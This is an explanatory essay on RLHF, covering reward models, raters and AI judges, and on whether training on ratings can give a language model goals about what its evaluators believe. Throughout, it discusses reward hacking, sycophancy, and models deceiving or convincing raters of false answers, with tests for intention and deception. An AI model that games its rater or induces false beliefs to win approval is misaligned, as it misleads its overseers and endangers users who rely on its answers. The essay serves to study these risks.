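# Do language models trained on ratings learn goals about what their evaluators believe?

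## How are language models trained on people's and AI systems' ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people rate highly. Developers use it, or a variant in which an AI system supplies the ratings, after a model has learned to predict text and before they release it as a chatbot or assistant. The rater, or evaluator, is the person or AI system whose judgement determines an answer's score. Approval is a favourable judgement by the rater. A grader is an automated rater, either a neural network or a script that runs tests.

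A rater approves of an answer after reading it and forming a belief about it, for example that it is correct. Training on this approval may only make the model more likely to produce text with a certain tone, length or degree of agreeableness. Or it may give the model a goal about the rater's beliefs, so that it chooses an answer because the answer will convince the rater. How plausible each possibility is depends partly on how the training works.

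A language model assigns probabilities to text. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from his course on RLHF, explains that the model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of words, and produces a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token from those so far. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) until it predicts trillions of tokens of text well. The resulting "base model" does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training turns the base model into a system that answers questions, and RLHF is one part of that process.

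### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI method that later work treats as the classic one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate answers that people had written to some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs of a better and a worse answer, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

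People are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries out. The team therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between such numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

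$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance.

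Fitting the reward model means choosing $\theta$ so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In the simple form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for summaries of Reddit posts, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

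where $D$ is the collection of comparisons and $E$ the average over it. The loss is close to zero when winners score far above losers, and it grows as the reward model gets pairs the wrong way round. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so developers set the zero point by convention.

The score is crude. Lambert points out that it combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length in one number, which also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. Raters also disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

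### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In RLHF, the language model receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually PPO in the early work) adjusts the language model's weights so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. The third stage at OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

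The reward in this stage has two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training adjusts $\phi$, the language model's weights, to make $R$ as large as possible on average over the prompts and the model's own answers. The first part of $R$ is the reward model's score, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the penalty, $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage). The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in *Unpacking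 DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty is 0.15. Averaged over the model's answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

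An episode, the unit of experience in reinforcement learning, consists here of one prompt and one complete answer, and the model receives a single reward for the whole answer. In most reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation for the next one, as a chess move changes the board. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard RLHF drops this feature, because the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset regardless of what the model just wrote. So within such an episode, the model has no opportunity to influence someone and then benefit from the change. Developers can also train on longer conversations, where this restriction is weaker.

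### Three kinds of rater

Paid annotators were the first raters, and according to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models. Annotators work under supervision and follow detailed instructions. Stiennon and colleagues answered their labelers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the prompt's author intended, and acknowledged that the contractors could get this wrong.

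Users of a deployed product rate answers to their own questions. A chatbot may show two answers side by side and ask which is better, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert observes that whether these ratings are used to train models or only to compare them depends on the product. He also asks whether people should rate answers to their own prompts at all, since this could reward sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of truth). Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) warn in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that tuning popular models on users' experience can create complicated feedback loops.

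AI judges came into large-scale use with Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2022. In the part that became influential, as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 7*, a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and some principles from a list written by people, which includes a principle about whether the answer is truthful. The developers check which letter the feedback model gives the higher probability and use that choice in place of a human comparison. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He also reports a rule of thumb that human ratings are noisy with little systematic bias, whereas AI ratings are consistent but systematically biased.

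A newer form of AI judging uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and its other criteria include clear organisation and engaging language. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this scheme as a way of extending reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks.

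In ordinary RLHF, annotators finish their comparisons before the language model's training against a reward model begins. During that training, the language model's answers are scored by the reward model, whose weights stay fixed while the language model's weights change. Constitutional AI works the same way, since its developers fit a preference model to the AI comparisons and train the language model against it. In rubric training, however, the AI judge reads the model's answers while training runs, with several calls to the judge for each answer, according to *PaperGym* (2026).

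Developers can involve people again, to some degree, by repeating the process. They collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had only been through the imitation stage, and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. People can thus compare answers from a model already trained on ratings, and developers use those comparisons to fit the next reward model.

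### From a reader's belief to a change in the weights

An annotator might read two answers to a question about a medicine, come to believe that the first is accurate and the second careless, and mark the first as better. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices gives higher scores to new answers that share features with the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

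The rater's belief shapes her choice, but the dataset records only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, not what she believed or whether she was right. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make this a central objection to the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. If a confident tone wins approval for a wrong answer, that tone is rewarded just as accuracy is.

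On one reading of this chain, training shapes only what text the model favours. The annotator's belief explains why the data came out as they did, and the model picks up a tendency towards confident, orderly answers without representing any reader. On the other reading, what the winning answers have in common is their effect on readers, and a model that can predict this effect may come to choose its words for the sake of it. Training has then shaped what the model tries to bring about in the rater. (There are intermediate possibilities, such as a model that caters to what it believes raters reward without trying to change anyone's mind.)

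The use of a frozen reward model somewhat supports the first reading, because no reader is present during reinforcement learning whose beliefs could change. This evidence is not conclusive, because reward still tends to go to text that would have persuaded the annotators, and the update makes such text more probable without determining why the model produces it.

### Reward hacking

A model engages in reward hacking when it scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer. In the images, this looked the same as reaching for the object, so people rated it as if the hand were reaching for it.

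Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarising models against the same reward model, with penalties of varying strength for drifting from the starting model. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with ones people had written. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the higher the predicted score, the less they liked the text. A milder flaw was that the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. When labelers had made such edits, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

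The robotic hand got high ratings because people believed something false. The over-trained summaries got high scores because of errors in the reward model, even though the people who read them disliked them. A high score from a reward model is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to convince people. AI judges also have blind spots, and *PaperGym* lists the exploitation of these among the main problems of rubric training.

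### Ratings alongside tests and checkers

For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) compares a model's mathematical answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) contrasts such fixed rules with learned reward models, which it describes as subjective, costly to build and prone to reward hacking. According to *PaperGym*, RLVR has become the dominant method for training models to reason. Ratings are still used because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct far more easily than whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful.

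Developers therefore combine the two. Lambert describes several published recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe he helped create, trains first on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on checkable problems to train its R1 model, and ended with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models of general preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines the two kinds of task in a single training loop, in which RLVR is the case where a program can check every criterion in the rubric. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics or coding, and then use them as teachers for one final model.

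The makers of the leading commercial models have not released full details of their training, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. It is therefore hard to say how much of a current model's reward depended on anyone's judgement rather than on automatic checks such as test scripts. A test script has no beliefs to influence, though a model may still find ways to pass it without solving the problem.

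## What would count as a goal about an evaluator's beliefs?

Suppose someone asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The accurate answer is that it depends on the dose and on how well the patient's kidneys work, and that the person should ask a pharmacist. The model instead writes a confident, well-organised answer that wrongly says the combination is safe. The rater has no medical training and no way to check. She believes the answer and gives it a high rating.

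### Five things that training might instil

Training on ratings like hers could have led to this answer in several ways. The simplest is a preference over outputs, a learned tendency to produce text with certain features, whatever their effect on the reader. Confident, orderly answers earned high ratings, so the model now writes them, and it would do so even if nobody were going to read them.

A rule conditioned on the rater is a tendency that varies with cues about the rater. For example, the model writes simply and confidently if the prompt contains "I'm not a doctor", but uses technical terms and adds qualifications if the prompt mentions a hospital ward. Agreeing with whatever view the rater states is another such rule. The model can apply these rules without representing what the rater thinks or what will happen when she reads the answer.

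A model that infers what the rater prefers and writes the answer she would reward does represent the rater. Similarly, a tailor who cuts wide lapels because a customer likes them has to know the customer's taste, but he has no wish to change it. In the medical example, the model writes a confident answer because it has inferred that this rater rewards confidence. The answer will also change what she believes about the medicines, but the model did not choose it for that reason.

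A model with a goal about the rater's beliefs chooses the answer because it will lead her to believe something, in this case that the answer is correct. It uses a confident tone because that helps convince her, and it would change the tone if a different one worked better. Such a goal need not be dishonest, since a model could aim to convince her of something true.

A model with a goal about the rating seeks a high score by any means, such as convincing the rater, exploiting an error in the rating software, or editing the file that holds the scores.

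Only goals about the rater's beliefs or about the rating involve changing something outside the text. A model with either goal succeeds only if something happens after it writes, in the rater's mind or in the record of scores. A preference over outputs concerns the text alone, and a rule conditioned on the rater matches the text to a cue. A model that follows what it believes the rater prefers matches the text to her taste, which is already settled when it starts to write.

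Real models may mix these tendencies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model might rely on rough rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. The paper studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This concept covers a model that follows what it believes the rater prefers, a model that has a goal about the rating, and a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

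### What each candidate predicts

All five candidates can produce the same wrong answer about the medicines, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which one produced it. Højmark and colleagues describe the same difficulty with graders. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aim. The candidates lead to different behaviour when circumstances change and the model knows about the change.

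| | (a) The rater turns out to be an expert | (b) This rater distrusts confident prose | (c) The score could rise without persuading anyone | (d) The rater could be convinced, but the rating would not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference over outputs | Same confident answer | Same confident answer | Same confident answer | Same confident answer |
| Rule conditioned on the rater | Switches to the style that training linked to experts, such as technical terms | Same answer, unless training linked a similar cue to another style | Same answer | Same answer |
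| Following the rater's believed preferences | Writes what it believes experts reward, probably the accurate answer | Writes cautiously, because she likes caution | Ignores the shortcut | Still writes what she likes |
| Goal about the rater's beliefs | Writes what would convince an expert: the accurate answer, or an error that an expert would miss | Writes cautiously, because caution convinces her; the false claim may stay | Ignores the shortcut and tries to convince her | Still tries to convince her |
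| Goal about the rating | Writes what would convince an expert, if that is the easiest route to the score | Writes cautiously, because caution raises the score | Takes the shortcut | Stops trying to convince her |

Expertise is a weak test, because the training data will include many experts and laypeople, and the model may have learned a standard style for each. It is less likely to have a stock response to one person's distrust of confident prose, so a model that adjusts to that distrust has probably represented something about that person. The shortcut and the fixed rating distinguish a goal about the rating from the other four candidates.

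None of the four cases, however, sharply separates a model that follows what it believes the rater prefers from one with a goal about her beliefs, because the writing people like is usually also the writing that convinces them. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what the model would do if the rater were going to believe its answer anyway. A model that caters to her taste would still have a reason to choose the confident version, because she likes confident prose, but a model whose goal is for her to believe the answer would not.

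### A counterfactual test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of question to define intention formally. In its simplest form, the definition says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

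The definition separates what an agent intends from what it only foresees. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. Likewise, a model that follows the rater's believed preferences may foresee that its answer will leave her with a false belief about the medicines, even though it does not write the answer in order to cause that belief.

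To state the test in symbols, call the model's answer $D$ (for decision), the rater's belief that the answer is correct $B$, and whatever the model is trying to increase $U$ (for utility). Let $\pi$ be the policy of giving the confident answer and $\hat\pi$ the policy of giving the cautious, accurate one. A policy is a rule for choosing answers. Applied to this example, the central condition in the definition is

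$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{B_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the model's estimate of the average utility of giving the confident answer. The right side is the same estimate for the cautious answer, supposing that in a set of situations $W$ the rater ends up believing whatever she would have believed after the confident one. If the inequality holds, the cautious answer's only disadvantage was that it would convince fewer people. The definition also requires $W$ to be as small as possible and forbids adding outcomes that are unnecessary to the explanation.

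Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 would believe either answer, 30 would believe only the confident one, and 10 would believe neither. A model whose only goal is to be believed gets an average of 0.9 from the confident answer and 0.6 from the cautious one. If those 30 raters were guaranteed to believe the cautious answer too, it would also be worth 0.9, so the condition holds. The model therefore intends to produce belief in those 30 raters. It does not intend to produce belief in the 60 who would have believed either answer, because its choice does not affect whether they believe it.

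A model that follows what it believes the raters prefer might instead value the confident answer at 1 and the cautious one at 0, because it believes they like confidence. Guaranteeing the raters' belief changes neither value. The condition fails because it would require 1 to be no greater than 0, so the model does not intend the belief.

No one can read these values off a real model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that relies only on behaviour:

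$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma\big(\mathcal{M}_{B_{\pi|W}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the actual situation, $\mathcal{M}_{B_{\pi|W}}$ is the same situation with the belief guaranteed, and $\Gamma$ gives the policy the model adopts in each. If guaranteeing the belief changes what the model does, the model intended the belief. In the medical example, an experimenter could tell the model that this rater believes whatever it writes, and see whether the model goes back to the accurate answer.

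Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best available policy in every altered situation and departs from its default policy only when it gains by doing so. The second condition matters in the example above, where guaranteed belief makes both answers worth 0.9. A model that gains nothing by switching might keep writing the confident answer, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence against a goal about beliefs than a changed answer is for one.

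### Trying the test on a language model

Ward and colleagues demonstrated the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with a question similar to the one about the medicines. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

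A rule that responds to cues in the prompt would explain the switch equally well. GPT-4 may have learned from medical texts that advice about aspirin comes once help is on the way, without having any goal about what the user does. One pair of prompts can't rule this out.

In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. In the control, the user mentioned an apple instead, and GPT-4 kept hinting. The change in behaviour was thus specific to the outcome named in the instructions, as one would expect if GPT-4 was pursuing that outcome.

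The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the word changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make C-4, which was all it was meant to change.

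In any experiment on raters' beliefs, a prompt that describes those beliefs might suggest other things too. For example, telling a model that the rater believes everything it writes might also suggest that she is vulnerable, or that someone is testing the model's honesty. A convincing experiment would use several different wordings to assure the model that the rater will believe it, and would compare the results with those from prompts that add equally striking but irrelevant facts about her.

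### Belief as a means and belief as an end

Under this definition, an agent that intends a final outcome also intends the steps that lead to it. A robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans and to operate the machine. Similarly, a model with a goal about the rating intends the rater to believe its answer whenever her belief produces the score. If her belief were guaranteed, the model would behave differently, just as a model that values the belief for itself would.

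*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to tell these two models apart. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is usually on the right, and ice sometimes makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that had learned this would set off to the left to end up on the right. But it would stop adapting to the ice if its position did not affect whether it found cheese, because it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

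In the medical example, the rater's belief corresponds to the mouse's position and the rating corresponds to the cheese. The question is whether the model still adapts to the way she forms beliefs after the rating has stopped depending on them. This is case (d) in the table, and in Kenton and colleagues' notation it becomes

$$P\big(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde B = b,\ \tilde R = r_0)\big) \;\neq\; P\big(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde B = b',\ \tilde R = r_0)\big)$$

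The tilde marks how something works, as opposed to its value on one occasion. $\tilde D$ is the model's rule for choosing answers, $\tilde B$ is the way the rater forms beliefs from what she reads, and $\tilde R$ is the way ratings arise. $do(\ldots)$ means an experimenter sets these mechanisms from outside. Under $b$ the rater trusts confident prose, under $b'$ she distrusts it, and under $r_0$ her rating is the same whatever she believes. If the model writes differently for a trusting and a distrustful rater even under $r_0$, influencing her belief may be a goal in itself. If the difference appears only when the rating depends on her belief, influencing that belief is a means to the rating.

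Kenton and colleagues also require that the adaptation disappear when the action has no effects, which here means that the rater never sees the answer. A model trying to convince her would then have no reason to adapt to her, but one that fits its prose to her taste out of habit might continue to adapt.

A thermostat would not adapt its behaviour if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most reinforcement learning, where the trained policy is frozen and only retraining would change it.

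Training on ratings similarly responds to how readers form beliefs, even if the model learns only a preference over outputs. If annotators had distrusted confident prose, for example, the model would have learned to write less confidently. To find out whether the finished model has a goal about beliefs, we must change what it is told about its reader and see whether it adapts. This is possible because, as Ward and colleagues point out, language models adjust to new information in a prompt without any change to their weights.

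### When is a misleading answer deceptive?

If the model had the accurate answer available and wrote the false one in order to be believed, most people would call this deception. Some definitions are broader. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, deliberately leaves out intentions and uses the term for behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. This is a reasonable definition for someone concerned with harm, since the patient is in equal danger whatever produced the answer. It is less helpful for finding out what training instils, because any of the five candidates could lead a rater into a false belief and earn a reward for it.

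*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues for a stricter standard, using a thought experiment about two coins. One coin decides whether a system says it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system says it will trade and will not admit it. This statement looks deceitful, but it came from coin flips and was not chosen for its effect on anyone.

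According to Shkolnikov, deceit requires an output that misrepresents information the system has, and an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. The objective may come from outside the system, so an aim instilled by training qualifies. Evidence of such deceit must show, among other things, that the model's probabilities favour the false answer, since random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely one. It must also show that this preference depends on the advantage of misleading someone.

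A simulated stock trader illustrates the second hurdle. If it has used an inside tip, it can protect its gains by denying the trade, but if it hasn't, it gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that tends to answer falsely in both situations may be unreliable, whereas one that does so only when it would gain is responding to the benefit of misleading. The same comparison works for the medicines. If the model gives false reassurance even to raters who would find the accurate answer just as convincing, a bad habit or a factual error is the more likely explanation.

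Shkolnikov tested these distinctions on two families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from the mechanism one might infer from it. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. So at least some models can pass a test of this kind, but this does not show that training on ratings made them sensitive to the recipient's knowledge.

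### Is talk of goals only a way of describing behaviour?

A sceptic may object that a language model computes probabilities for tokens, and that "goal" is just a convenient label for patterns in its output. On this view, there is no fact beyond those patterns about whether the model wanted the rater to believe its answer or simply wrote in a style that people find convincing.

One reply accepts much of this but appeals to interpretationism, the position in the philosophy of mind that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and acts rationally predicts its actions well enough. Kenton and colleagues start from a related idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems "moved by reasons". If having a goal means being predictable in this way, the five candidates are still different hypotheses, because they predict different behaviour.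 Attributing a goal about beliefs to the model implies that it will change its answer when the evaluator's belief is guaranteed, whereas the sceptic's description in terms of style implies that it won't.

Whether such attributions predict anything can partly be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease. They asked the model 16 differently framed questions about each case. Some were about how likely the disease was, and others called for a decision or offered a bet. They used the answers to some of the questions to infer a single number representing the model's degree of belief, then used that number to predict the other answers. With highly capable models, the predictions put the actual answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker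 models were much less predictable.

This is good evidence that "belief" can be more than a loose metaphor for capable models, at least in questions with two possible states of the world. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the prompts often specified what the model should try to achieve. Smolin and Wilder did not ask whether a model also pursues its own aims regarding its reader.

The sceptic has a stronger case for doubting that goals are all-or-nothing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a continuous measure, based on how well assuming a goal predicts what a system does. It also criticises Kenton and colleagues' method for depending on how one draws the causal diagram, since the method can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that is essentially the same. If goals come in degrees, it makes sense to ask how much better a model's behaviour is predicted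 by a goal about the rater's beliefs than by a preference over outputs or a rule conditioned on the rater.

A sceptic can always explain the model's behaviour without a goal by adding more rules. If the model writes cautiously for a rater who distrusts confidence, training may have taught it a rule for that cue. Experiments can make this explanation harder to defend by using facts about the rater that the model is unlikely to have met before. The sceptic then needs another rule for each new fact the model adapts to correctly, while one hypothesis about its goal covers them all.

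### Can a model aim at the beliefs of an AI judge?

AI judges and reward models produce many of the ratings used in current training. If they have no beliefs, a model trained against them may seem unable to learn a goal about what its evaluator believes.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that, even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may not be accurate. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states represent the world but points out that this doesn't make those states beliefs, since belief is only one kind of representation and has its own standards of correctness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets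 out four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief and allows that language models may have nothing that meets them.

The disagreement is largely about what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder's results should persuade an interpretationist that a highly capable AI judge has beliefs about the answers it reads, or something close to them, but they will not persuade someone who thinks a belief requires the right kind of internal state. They also found that a model's inferred beliefs shift meaningfully as it reasons, so a judge that reasons before giving a score could become convinced while reasoning. Their method is hard to apply to a reward model, which returns a single number and does not answer differently framed questions.

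The objection is weaker than it first appears, because what an agent intends depends on how it sees the world. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know the man was his uncle. Similarly, a model that takes its grader to be a reader with opinions can try to change those opinions, even if the grader has none. The attempt would be based on a mistake, but it would still explain what the model wrote.

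The causal test can be applied even to an evaluator without beliefs, as long as there is some state between the answer and the score that an experimenter can hold fixed. If an AI judge writes "this answer is correct" before giving a score, that written verdict is such a state. A reward model may have internal features that play a similar role, though they would be harder to find. A simple test script may have nothing between the output and the score except the mechanical check itself. In that case, a model could have a goal about the score but not a separate goal about the evaluator's judgement.

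Reward models also have a connection to human belief that test scripts lack. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward recommender systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, in the hope that the systems would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to data about how people responded in the past, people's susceptibility to influence shapes the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Annotators' susceptibility can similarly shape the scores of a reward model fitted to their choices. The reward model may have no beliefs of its own, but a language model trained on its scores could learn to aim at what readers like those annotators would believe.

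## Does training on ratings reward more than style?

A language model trained on annotators' choices may write more of the kind of text that swayed them, even if it isn't trying to sway anyone. Whether it is likely to try depends on how rewards change a network and which effects of an answer can change its rating.

### Reward strengthens whatever produced the answer

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the algorithm moves the model's weights $\phi$ in proportion to

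$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model, and moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ makes that answer more likely. The reward $R(x,y)$ scales the step. Developers usually subtract an average reward first, so that answers worse than average become less likely. The reward is used to update the weights, but the network never receives it as an input.

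The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that trained agents don't generally try to obtain it. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training makes the robot better at noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot has no particular reason to start seeking button presses, because computations about the button played no part in the behaviour that earned the reward.

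Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, which need not be agents that want reward. It selects just as strongly for any other trait that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced animals that mostly want other things, such as food. If confident answers earn high ratings throughout training, a model that simply writes confidently does as well as one that wants high ratings.

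The argument is disputed. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two views. Turner holds that reward becomes a goal only under narrow conditions, while the writer Gwern, in a reply, holds that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The views differ partly because they concern different algorithms. Turner's argument is about methods like the one above, and it is weaker for systems that search for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

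Turner argued against the idea that models come to value the reward signal. Even if he is right, his argument does not rule out a goal about the rater's beliefs, because a belief is a state of the world, like rubbish in a bin, and the rater forms it before giving the reward. If the computations behind a well-rated answer included a prediction that the rater would doubt a claim without a source, training would strengthen that prediction and its influence on the answer.

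So it matters what a model already computes when reinforcement learning begins. A robot that learns from scratch starts with no representation of a rater, but a pretrained language model may already predict how readers will react, because it was trained on exam advice, advertising copy, book reviews and discussions of how developers train AI systems. Turner has since accepted that pretraining makes it more plausible for reinforcement learning to strengthen thoughts about reward, and the same reasoning applies to thoughts about readers.

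### Which effects of an answer can change its rating

The style view also draws support from the fact that a rating doesn't depend on what happens after it is given. An annotator who approves of advice about two medicines does not find out whether anyone took them. Her rating cannot reward the model for what happens to the patient, or for what she thinks a week later. Ordinary RLHF also uses a frozen reward model and episodes of one answer each, so during training the model has no evaluator whose beliefs it could change and no later answer in which it could benefit from changing them.

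These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF rewards long-term influence over people, but they do not apply to the belief a rater forms between reading an answer and rating it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action is enough to get the high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps. It counts sycophancy in individual replies as single-step. An answer that convinces a rater of something false also needs only one step, so shortening the episode does not protect against it.

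The opposing argument starts from this short-term effect. A confident tone earns a high rating by making a good impression, and only when it does. Raters who like a cheerful tone in a birthday message would find it irritating in a reply about a bereavement. A model that predicts the impression can adjust its style, and so avoid the loss of reward when a fixed style would make a bad impression.

Differences between raters might add to this advantage, but only if the model can tell the raters apart. Suppose half of the raters are laypeople, who prefer a plain answer to a technical one 80% of the time, and half are specialists with the opposite preference. If prompts contain no clues about the rater, the reward model learns to score the two styles equally, and the model gains nothing by adapting. If prompts show which group the rater belongs to, a model that always writes plainly wins half of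 its comparisons, while one that adapts wins 80%.

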